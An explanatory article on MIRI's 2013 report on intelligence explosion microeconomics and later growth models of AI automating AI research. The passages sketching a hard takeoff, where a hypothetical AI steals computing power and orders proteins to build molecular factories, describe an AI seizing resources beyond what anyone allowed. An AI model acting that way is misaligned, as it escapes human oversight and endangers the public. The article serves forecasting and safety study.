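# MIRI's 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" and the debate over it

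## What MIRI published and the question it posed

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would start a chain of ever more capable successors, which he called an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked whether such a chain would die out, grow steadily or keep accelerating, and how anyone could tell in advance. MIRI is a nonprofit whose stated mission is to make the arrival of smarter-than-human AI go well.

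MIRI announced the report on its blog on 29 April 2013. The post, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, is little more than the abstract. It gives the length as 93 pages, describes the report as an account of one of the open problems in MIRI's research programme, and links to two places for discussion, a public thread on the website LessWrong and a private mailing list that technical readers could apply to join.

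The report came out at a slightly odd time, sixteen days after MIRI (2013) told its supporters that it would cut back on public outreach and turn to mathematical research. Strategic research, meaning work on how AI will develop and what to do about it, would get a minority of the budget because good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people had the knowledge and analytic skill for it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly. Mathematics was easier to share with other researchers. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI's posting it.

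Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on the report's strategic question. He seems to have wanted to state it somewhat like a mathematics problem, so that an economist with no background in AI risk could work on it. His list of what a suitable investigator should know begins with mathematical economics, and he expressly left out familiarity with earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. When he introduced the report on LessWrong, he said he hoped for further work by "economists or economically literate modelers". Meanwhile, in the *MIRI May Newsletter*, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, was asking for volunteer advisers in economics and game theory.

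Yudkowsky first planned the report as a series of posts. He described the finished text, some 40,000 words, as a compact successor to his earlier debates with the economist Robin Hanson. The two had debated on a blog in 2008 and live in 2011, and both debates came out as a free e-book on 4 September 2013 (MIRI, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook!*, 2013). The report is the e-book's last chapter and fills about a fifth of it. Yudkowsky last revised the separate edition on 13 September.

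### Good's argument and the fission pile

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The weak point in Good's argument is the size of the steps. Suppose that a gain of one unit in a machine's ability lets it give its successor only half a unit more, that this half-unit leads to a gain of a quarter, and so on. The gains continue indefinitely, but their total never exceeds two units. Good's conclusion requires each gain to produce another at least as large, or nearly as large for long enough. The philosopher David Chalmers had used the term "proportionality thesis" for the assumption that an increase in intelligence yields an equal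 increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky calls the quantity at issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a mind gains when it uses the output of its thinking to produce more, faster or better-designed thinking.

He distinguished this from a general speeding-up of the economy, for which models already existed. In 1998, Hanson had modeled what would happen if computers could run software emulations of scanned human brains, which he calls ems, and concluded that the world economy would double within months. Nobody in his model is smarter than a human or designs a smarter mind. Anders Sandberg surveyed models of technological speedup in 2010 and found a notable lack of any that covered an intelligence explosion itself.

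To show how much a small difference in returns can matter, Yudkowsky used the example of the first human-made critical fission reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reaction in such a pile of uranium and graphite depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dwindles if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. Fermi's team kept k below one with a neutron-absorbing rod, which they drew out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then flattened. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

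With the rod in that position, k was 1.0006, so the reaction rate doubled about every 1,150 generations of neutrons. How long that took depended on the time between generations. Fission releases most neutrons immediately, but about 0.6 percent come later, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Counting only the immediate, or prompt, neutrons, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain a chain reaction, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons allowed. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took Fermi's pile in Chicago 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

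Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, but he drew two lessons from the story. The first is that the size of a return is separate from how long it takes to arrive. An AI would get returns sooner by rewriting its own software than by waiting for a new chip factory. The second is that past behavior can be a poor guide to what happens next. Someone who knew only the pile's record would have expected the trace to flatten again, as it had after every earlier pull, but Fermi understood the atoms and knew it would not. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understands comparably well how hard it is to improve a thinking program, so he hoped only to learn roughly whether the metaphorical k is below one, just above it or far above it.

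### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

For each of those ranges he sketched an argument and a world to go with it.

The case for a fizzle starts from computer science, where many search problems grow exponentially. Each further step of performance then takes a multiple of the work the last one took, and an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back only about log(*w*). If it reinvests that, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), then log(*w* + log(*w* + log(*w*))). With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so there is almost nothing left to gain after one round. If AI worked this way, engineers could build an artificial John von Neumann, but a million of them would accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and humans would remain cheaper to produce. Faster chips would achieve so little that nobody would pay for the next factory, and life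 would go on mostly as before for centuries.

One early reader questioned the arithmetic of this argument, unsure what units it used for cognitive work. The objection is a good one, because the result depends on the unit. An investment of 1,000 hours returns 6.9 hours, but the same investment written as 3.6 million seconds returns 15 seconds. The sequence settles down in either case, so the qualitative point stands, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much an AI would gain before it stalls. Yudkowsky wanted economists to turn sketches like this one into proper growth curves.

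The middle case, combustion, is based on the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, as expected if k is slightly above one. The economy already contains many clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and on this view it makes little difference if some of them run on silicon. Any single AI is insignificant beside more than seven billion people, so AI advances mainly through contributions from the whole economy. As machines take over more of the thinking, growth gradually speeds up, perhaps to the economy doubling every month to a year. The upheaval is unprecedented but leaves people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

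Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion. He argued that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce each large gain in ability. He also argued that all the compound growth since the invention of agriculture has come from people who could not enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms their neurons run. An AI could do all of that, so its growth should rise sharply above the human curve. In his scenario, the first system to get sustained returns rewrites its software and buys or steals more computing power. By the time those quick gains run out, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold, a problem still open in 2013. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular factories. Such a rise from modest to vastly superhuman ability,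 too fast for people to respond to, is called a hard takeoff or, in slang, "foom".

The scenarios combine large returns on self-improvement with fast growth, and Yudkowsky admitted that the two could occur separately. An AI might get large returns from every round of improvement and still need a year to build factories between rounds. Its k would be high, but its growth would be slow enough to watch. Yudkowsky included molecular factories in his story to remove that delay, so a reader who doubts them can accept all his claims about returns on thinking and still reject the speed.

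### Why economics, and what the question leaves out

Yudkowsky looked to economics for his model because he expected a capable AI to behave like a firm, which looks for ways around obstacles, buys its inputs where they are cheapest and invests where it expects the highest return. A uranium pile, by contrast, does not respond to a control rod by pushing it back out. He expected the AI to go as far as stealing poorly defended computers if its goals allowed. He took his title from microeconomics because it is the branch of economics that studies individual agents.

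Yudkowsky did not insist on a precise definition of intelligence. For other purposes he defines it as efficient cross-domain optimization, which means hitting narrow targets among the possible outcomes, in many fields, with little computation. But he argued that someone asking why fire is hot should not have to start by defining fire as the release of phlogiston, because that definition is a theory about the answer, and a wrong one. A definition can also decide the question by accident. Matthew Mahoney had proposed that a program improves itself only if, in isolation, it increases its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. This quantity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. The proof does not show whether a machine can invent powerful technologies, since inventing them requires no such increase.

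Yudkowsky set aside the large questions of what the AI wants and whether anybody would stop it. He had watched people argue in a circle, dismissing the intelligence explosion because governments would prevent it, then dismissing the possibility that governments would fail because there would be no explosion. He therefore asked how fast an agent could improve if it tried as hard as it could and met only obstacles that already exist, including ordinary firewalls. He thought it fairly safe to assume the agent would try hard, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. This question is also the natural one to start with, since nobody needs a policy for slowing down self-improvement that would be slow anyway.

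Yudkowsky's question leaves out laws, rivals and design choices, so an answer to it estimates the fastest possible ascent and becomes a forecast only once those factors are added back. The answer also doesn't settle whether the outcome would be good. Yudkowsky thought high returns would raise the stakes of human choices, for better or worse depending on the goals people manage to build in.

### From arguments to growth curves

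Yudkowsky proposed a three-step programme that works from what he called microfoundations, the underlying causes of a growth curve.

In Step One, a modeller writes one person's position as functions that relate investment to output. If someone believes that ability rises with the logarithm of computing power, the modeller should be able to calculate the ability that a given amount of computing power implies, without further judgment. The modeller also records which curves the person thinks past observations rule out, and how the person assumes the curves constrain one another. This step doesn't establish whether the position is correct, but it might show that the position has absurd implications. Yudkowsky required, among other things, that investigators habitually ask how a formula in which intelligence needs exponentially larger brains can be consistent with the brains of humans and chimpanzees.

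Step Two puts several positions into one model built from shared parts. Its main product would be a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which historical facts are hard to reconcile with those assumptions. Whoever compiles the table should not yet take sides.

Step Three is the only step meant to produce an answer. The modeller sets up a range of possible causes wide enough to contain something like the truth, gives simpler and more regular ones a higher starting probability, updates those probabilities on history and sees what the remaining possibilities predict. This differs from extending the single curve that best fits the past, which would hide uncertainties. For example, nobody knows how hard it was for evolution to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. Even with this method, Yudkowsky expected no more than a handful of crude yes-or-no answers. He estimated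 that the whole project would be at least as large as a doctoral thesis, and noted that macroeconomists, with far more data, still disagree about whether to stabilize inflation.

He sorted the questions by whether new information seemed obtainable and whether it would change what people should do. Three looked promising on both counts:

- Could an AI that is duller than a human, but finds it easier to modify itself, set off an explosion? This bears on how early to worry. Yudkowsky's guess was that the trigger lies well above an improved optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) and well below a fast, massively parallel von Neumann.
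- How steep is the curve of self-improvement near human level? If the easy gains are already gone by then, the world may have time to react.
- Will the early stages be smooth or jerky? Smooth growth would make a slowly improving system less alarming.

Yudkowsky already held opinions on some other questions but thought a formal argument would be worthwhile. These were whether human intelligence is the highest possible, whether Good's argument succeeds, and whether the explosion would be local or global. A local explosion would happen inside one project that outpaces the rest of the world, while a global one would be spread over many projects that trade their gains.

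Yudkowsky placed the timing of an intelligence explosion among the things one would love to know and cannot. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated in 1988 how much computing power would equal a human brain. Supercomputers reached his figure in 2008, ahead of his schedule, and no human-level AI appeared. The date depends on too many unknowns multiplied together. Yudkowsky's median estimate was 45 years earlier than his colleague Carl Shulman's, and the two were still trying to find out why. Yudkowsky was equally doubtful that one could learn what the last warning sign would look like, or how much better researchers would help an AI project compared with a thousandfold increase in computing power. That last doubt looks premature, since the trade-off between research effort and computing power became a central quantity in later models of AI improving AI.

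### First readers, and what came of the offer

The reader who questioned the units also asked who the report was for. Most of it read like a blog post, the reader said, which might put off a newcomer who had opened a formal-looking PDF to decide whether MIRI deserved attention. The report also referred to a graph that it didn't include. The same reader wanted more computational complexity theory, which studies what a given amount of computation can and cannot achieve. The argument for a fizzle rests on claims of that sort, so this was a gap in substance as well as style. Another commenter, replying to Yudkowsky's post, thought a competent technical writer could get a good paper or two out of the material within a week, after heavy cutting. MIRI published the report itself, and its *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) does not list it among the papers meant for journals.

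A deeper worry is that the inquiry presumes its result. The title names one of the three outcomes. Yudkowsky wrote that he already gave foom a high probability, that a formal argument for it would not change his plans, and that if a trustworthy-looking model came out against it, he would probably expect to find a mistake in the model. He also allowed for "unknown unknowns", arguing that a superhuman agent would seek out the favourable surprises in physics and ignore the unfavourable ones. He recognised that this argument would be impossible to refute whatever the facts were, and he insisted that the rest of his case should stand without it. This is unusually candid, and Step One offers some protection by requiring him to write down his own assumptions along with everyone else's. But Yudkowsky also set the terms on which MIRI would pay for the work, and these might have made an economist who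 expected a fizzle hesitate to apply. Applicants had to convince MIRI that they had no strong bias in any direction, including towards neutral or uncertain results, and their model had to compete with the informal reasoning that MIRI's staff already trusted.

Hanson used the mailing list to read an early draft of a study, and he wrote about one of its findings before publication, according to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*. The study, which appeared in August 2013, was by Katja Grace, a visiting researcher at MIRI who had already helped Yudkowsky with his report. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) measured how much of the improvement in fields such as chess programs and factoring large numbers came from better methods and how much from better hardware. It supplied the kind of data the programme called for, but it did not model anyone's position.

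MIRI also had to commission this study. In its review of 2013, published the following February, MIRI credits the report with making possible no other study. The report's web page had drawn about 3,500 visitors, not counting downloads of the PDF, compared with about 15,500 for Muehlhauser's post on when AI would arrive, a question Yudkowsky had set aside as unanswerable. MIRI decided to stop conducting large strategic projects itself and instead describe open questions for others to take up. It planned to write these descriptions for graduate students, who, unlike experienced professors, were asking for topics.

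## Formal models of AI improving AI

Yudkowsky's report contains two small growth models, one in which AI self-improvement fizzles out and one in which it leads to an intelligence explosion. He offered neither as a forecast, but later estimates fall between the two.

The fizzle model is the logarithmic formula, whose values barely rise after the first round. With an initial effort *w* of 100, an extra unit of effort returns about a hundredth of a unit, so the metaphorical k is roughly 0.01. The formula levels off partly because it adds only the latest return to the original *w*. An AI that went on working would add each day's output to everything it had done before, and the logarithm of that growing total has no upper limit. With logarithmic returns alone, its ability would therefore keep rising, but very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of time.

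The second model assumes that computers double in speed every 18 months, the popular form of Moore's law, and that the researchers run on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 calendar months and the one after that takes 4.5. The series adds up to 36 months, when speed becomes infinite.

If the researchers benefit from each small gain immediately, instead of waiting for a full doubling, their speed becomes infinite sooner. Let τ be the time they experience, in months, and *s* their speed relative to today's. Moore's law gives *s* = 2^(τ/18), and experienced time passes at the rate dτ/dt = *s*. The calendar time until their speed becomes infinite is the integral of 2^(−τ/18) over τ from zero to infinity, which is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Yudkowsky wrote an equation of the same form but used one letter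 for both τ and *s*.

Yudkowsky had raised the issue in 2001 with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. Kurzweil had a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, later a thousand brains and later still a billion, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would stay the same once minds with a billion times the computing power were designing the chips. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep Moore's law going, and seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the designers got better. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Kurzweil had answered on the spot and had reportedly changed his position since.

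Yudkowsky thought it would take a remarkable coincidence for chip design to become so much harder just when AIs took it over. Minds running a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and through the time from Socrates's birth to Turing's death in under 21 hours. He found it hard to believe that their next generation of chips would still take 18 months. The only conclusion he trusted was that faster researchers should beat the human trend. He did not trust the figure of 36 months, or even the shape of the curve, since physical limits would interfere.

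Yudkowsky then overreached by arguing that any regular curve of difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could never have kept up exponential progress. That would follow if human effort had stayed constant, but by his own account Intel had put in exponentially more researcher-hours. Exponentially growing effort can sustain exponential progress even when every doubling takes much more work than the last. His report includes a more informative fact, which is that computing power had doubled faster than the investment behind it. Economists have since built a test on that kind of comparison.

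### When the loop speeds up

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) models the growth rate of intelligence as the effort put into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Most later models hold hardware fixed and consider only improvements in software. Yudkowsky had also moved in that direction. At seventeen he used to ask what would happen when computers did the research on computers, but by 2013 he expected an AI to gain mainly from better algorithms and from spreading onto existing machines.

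The central quantity in these models is r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software then doubles the workforce, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before.

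Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and efficiency goes to infinity at eight months. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and three months, and the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months, even with four AIs working.

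The threshold at r = 1 differs from the one at k = 1, above which Fermi's pile grew exponentially. In the software models, growth is exponential at r = 1 and faster than exponential above it. Below 1, the growth rate falls, but software keeps improving without an upper bound, at least until physical limits intervene. With r at 0.5, software improves by the same absolute amount every month. By contrast, the gains from a chain with k below 1 add up to a finite total however long it runs.

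Forethought calls any case with r below 1 a "fizzle", but this can be a much milder slowdown than Yudkowsky's scenario of the same name. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

Yudkowsky's two models are the extremes of this scale. In the Moore's law model, every doubling takes the same amount of research, which makes r infinite. In the logarithmic model, r falls towards zero as effort accumulates.

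### Estimates of r

One attraction of r is that people can estimate it before AI does the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. For example, across many families of algorithms, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Forethought says to treat this estimate with particular suspicion.

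More careful estimates fit a model to the history of one field, usually with the number of active researchers as the measure of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared several of these with his own:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
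| Language models, cost of training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly cost of running (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central figures are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above 1. Forethought's best guess was initially about 1 to 4. It started from figures like these and allowed perhaps a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more computing power every year when the historical gains were made, and the scenario assumes no such growth. Each of these adjustments is a judgment, and each is large enough to move the estimate across 1.

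Converting r to a timetable is shakier still. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write r as λ/β, where λ measures how much progress speeds up when the research workforce grows and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If the workforce grows in proportion to the software level *A*, the growth rate of software is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so progress accelerates when λ exceeds β. They averaged Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

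A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by more than two and a half, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that hold research back. Tadepalli allows λ to be at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r of about 1.39, each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. Progress still accelerates, so the prediction of acceleration is again less sensitive to the assumptions than the predicted date is.

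The historical record may also mislead in ways that no choice of λ can correct. Some advances help only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Because computing power has grown over time, the record will therefore make software research look more productive than it would be on fixed hardware. The number of people publishing papers is also a crude measure of research effort, and using it could bias the estimate in either direction. Finally, most of the estimates concern the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends directly on the computing power needed to run one.

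These data also bear on the objection from computational complexity, which the argument for a fizzle rests on. Many important problems have no known method that avoids exponential work in the worst case, and an algorithm that is already close to optimal can't be improved much. The objection has some support. In the survey of algorithm families that Forethought used, close to half had seen essentially no gain in efficiency on large problems over several decades.

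But worst cases are a poor guide to the cases people need to solve. Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, seems to need exponential time in the worst case. Yet research on programs that solve it has an estimated r of 3.5, the highest among the individual fields Forethought considered. So the theory can't show that returns to AI research are low, though it does give a reason to expect r to vary widely across parts of the work and to fall as the easy gains run out.

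### Telescope time

All of this treats thinking as the only thing research needs, but Yudkowsky recognized that access to instruments can also limit it. He observed that if every astronomer suddenly thought twice as fast, the main effect would be more frustration over access to telescopes. Particle physicists also wait for accelerators, while mathematicians are limited almost entirely by their own thinking. As a rough test of which limit applies to a field, he suggested looking at whether its laboratories close overnight. Most close so that people can sleep, which implies that researchers are scarcer than instruments, but closing a particle accelerator overnight would be unthinkable.

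AI research does badly on this test, because training a leading model occupies large data centers continuously for months. The test is crude, since anyone who owns expensive machines will run them all night whether or not better ideas would help more. But an automated workforce could be enormous compared with the equipment it has to share. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computers can produce about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. At 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. The first ones might need far more. Forethought pointed out that if an AI needed thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

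Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power in AI research, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, and a software explosion could happen. In a second version, where experiments must grow along with the largest models, the elasticity is about zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Better algorithms don't automatically solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training the next model by the same factor. The largest models can then grow, and the experiments must grow with them. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on both computing power and wages, and called for randomised trials.

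Which version is right depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which is some evidence for the first version. But the transformer performed poorly at small scale, so a researcher limited to small runs might have passed it over. AI researchers could also get more from a fixed budget by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping it once the answer is clear and choosing experiments better, though no one knows how much this would help.

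Yudkowsky's general answer to bottlenecks was that a rational agent spends its money on whatever is scarcest. Scientists can't buy faster brains, so there has been little reason to build instruments for scientists who think a thousand times faster. But he accepted that instruments take longer to build than algorithms take to rewrite, and that this wait might slow an AI's self-improvement as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. His AI avoids the wait by using molecular factories. These don't help in the software models, which assume a fixed stock of chips that an AI can only use better.

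Training runs also cause delay, since the longest take three months or more. Forethought suggested using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become thirty times more efficient, a company could finish its next run in a third of the time and still use a tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Repeating this would shrink the delay towards zero, so Forethought expected training time to be more likely to postpone an explosion than to prevent it. This works as long as gains of that size keep coming and shorter runs teach a model just as well. Chan and colleagues said there was no direct evidence on how far such workarounds can go.

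### Work that AI cannot yet do

The models above begin when AI can do all of AI research. Before then, the tasks that still need people may limit how fast research moves, just as one slow stage limits a production line's output however fast the other stages become.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek modelled AI as one sector in an economy whose sectors contribute to one another's progress. They derived conditions under which quantities such as automated research labour and economic output reach infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues summarised the result as showing that if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware research, it could in principle cause an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. The result is theoretical, and data are still missing on which tasks will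 resist automation and how much they would slow the rest.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objected to a more basic assumption, that a single number can measure research effort. This assumption implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli found this implausible, so he divided research into tasks. In his model, AI can improve by becoming more efficient at the tasks it already does or by becoming capable of new ones.

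In his model, an explosion requires a return above 1 on both efficiency and new capabilities. Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If AI gains only new capabilities, the same chips are spread over more tasks and no workers are added.

To estimate the return on efficiency, Tadepalli divided the growth of efficiency in recent years, about 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, by the growth of research staff at leading AI companies, about 0.86, which gives the 1.07 in the table. For capability, he used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of the longest software and research tasks that AI completes successfully half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculated that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work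 that still needs humans. Counting only the share of the trend that comes from better software, he arrived at a return of 3.45.

He then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the ranges he considered plausible, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warned against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect the spread of published evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise figure. He put more trust in the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of draws. The rate of efficiency growth also matters more than all the other inputs combined. The share of draws that produced an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

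A return of 1.07 is so close to the threshold that small choices of method can move it to the other side. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of efficiency growth, only one of which measured the cost of running models, as his theory requires. Using that estimate alone, 1.17 a year, would raise the return to 1.36. He measured research effort by staff numbers, which leave out the researchers' extra computing power and any work AI was already doing for them. Counting either would make research effort grow faster and lower both returns.

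Tadepalli's capability figure looks more reliable, but it uses the mix of short and long jobs in METR's test of 96 tasks as a stand-in for the mix in real AI research. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli also left out the computing power that experiments need. Even a draw in which both returns are well above 1 could therefore run into the limit Whitfill and Wu described. To check for that, outsiders would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

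## Evidence from evolution, chess and human research

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, and Yudkowsky thought its history was evidence against an intelligence explosion fizzling out. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had taken natural selection ten times as long as the one before, the step to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about 32 million years.

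One objection is that these are three named points on the fossil record, and nobody knows whether the two steps between them were equally large. Yudkowsky first answered that preserved tools, campfires, throat shapes and a chart of brain sizes looked to him like steady or slightly accelerating improvement, though he admitted this was hand-waving. His second answer was that if returns had fallen steeply, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have caught up, so chimpanzees would by now be using simple language. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because Neanderthals and other close relatives lived alongside *Homo sapiens* until tens of thousands of years ago. The lack of rivals today may owe as much to extinction as to one species outpacing the others.

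Yudkowsky also drew evidence from brain size. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses, perhaps the immune system. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky inferred that better neural algorithms had raised the return on each additional bit of brain. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can increase total spending on lighting because the same money buys more light.

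Brains could also have grown because cooked food made them easier to fuel, or because rivalry within larger groups made thinking more valuable. Yudkowsky accepted that the argument gives no numerical estimates, and that Neanderthal brains, which may have been larger than ours, suggest little recent pressure for larger brains. But a fourfold increase in brain size over five million years is evidence against any theory in which each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

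### What a mutation has to be worth

The most precise of the evolutionary arguments uses a standard result from population genetics. If a mutation makes its carriers fitter than average by a fraction *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. Spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage therefore has about a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 768 generations to do so, or roughly 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations.

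The 1.8 million years since *Homo erectus* contain about 72,000 generations, enough for about 94 mutations with a 3 percent advantage to spread one after another, but only nine with a 0.3 percent advantage. Many mutations can spread at once, so the total could be higher, but these counts matter for complex machinery, in which one change becomes useful only after another is common. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, evolution would have become very slow.

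This also gave Yudkowsky an answer to the objection that years are a poor measure of evolutionary effort. Even stronger selection can't spread mutations that have come to give their carriers almost no benefit. He thought the last two million years probably did contain far more optimization than their length suggests, because selection may have concentrated on brains once hominids competed mainly by their wits. He had also been shocked by a claim that human genetic change had sped up a hundredfold since the start of farming. He took stronger selection to mean that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is larger than the time between them implies, because more optimization went into it.

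The calculation sets a minimum for fitness but does not directly constrain intelligence. A slightly cleverer hominid might have won many more mates, while an AI working on protein folding gets no such advantage from being slightly better. Yudkowsky conceded this for runaway sexual selection. The calculation therefore rules out steeply falling returns in fitness, but it rules them out in intelligence only if fitness and intelligence rose roughly together.

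### Thresholds and lucky planets

Even if returns never fell, the largest gain may not be repeatable. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and pass knowledge on through speech and writing. Perhaps most of the progress from chimpanzees to the Moon landing came from crossing the threshold to sharing knowledge this way, in which case a somewhat better brain would not bring a comparable gain.

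Yudkowsky replied that humans may be barely over the threshold, since they can't copy a skill from one head to another as AIs could. He then gave a good counterargument. A thousand beings who share 1 percent of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, yet a thousand who share everything might still lose to a hundred million who share 1 percent. The first step in sharing could therefore matter more than all the later ones combined. He pointed to the printing press as a later improvement in sharing that seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, but admitted that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain. He found it harder to believe that every big threshold lies in the past. His doubt is a reasonable prior, but the fossil record provides little evidence for it.

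He was more dismissive of the idea of a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can understand anything. Some people never manage to learn linear algebra, so if there is such a threshold, our species has not fully crossed it.

Another worry is that intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, and that we don't notice because planets where it failed to evolve have no one to observe the failure. Yudkowsky illustrated this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. Hardly any succeed, but those who do will have spent about as long, on average, on the hundred-hour locks as on the ten-hour ones. Similarly, if intelligent life requires several unlikely steps, the species that get through them should find the steps spread roughly evenly over their planet's history. Earth's history of life covers about four billion years,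 so the few million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* are too short to be a plausible hard step. Luck could have hidden the difficulty of evolving complex cells, and perhaps of evolving an animal like a mouse, but it probably didn't hide much difficulty in those last few million years, the period Yudkowsky's argument relies on.

### What evolution was selecting for

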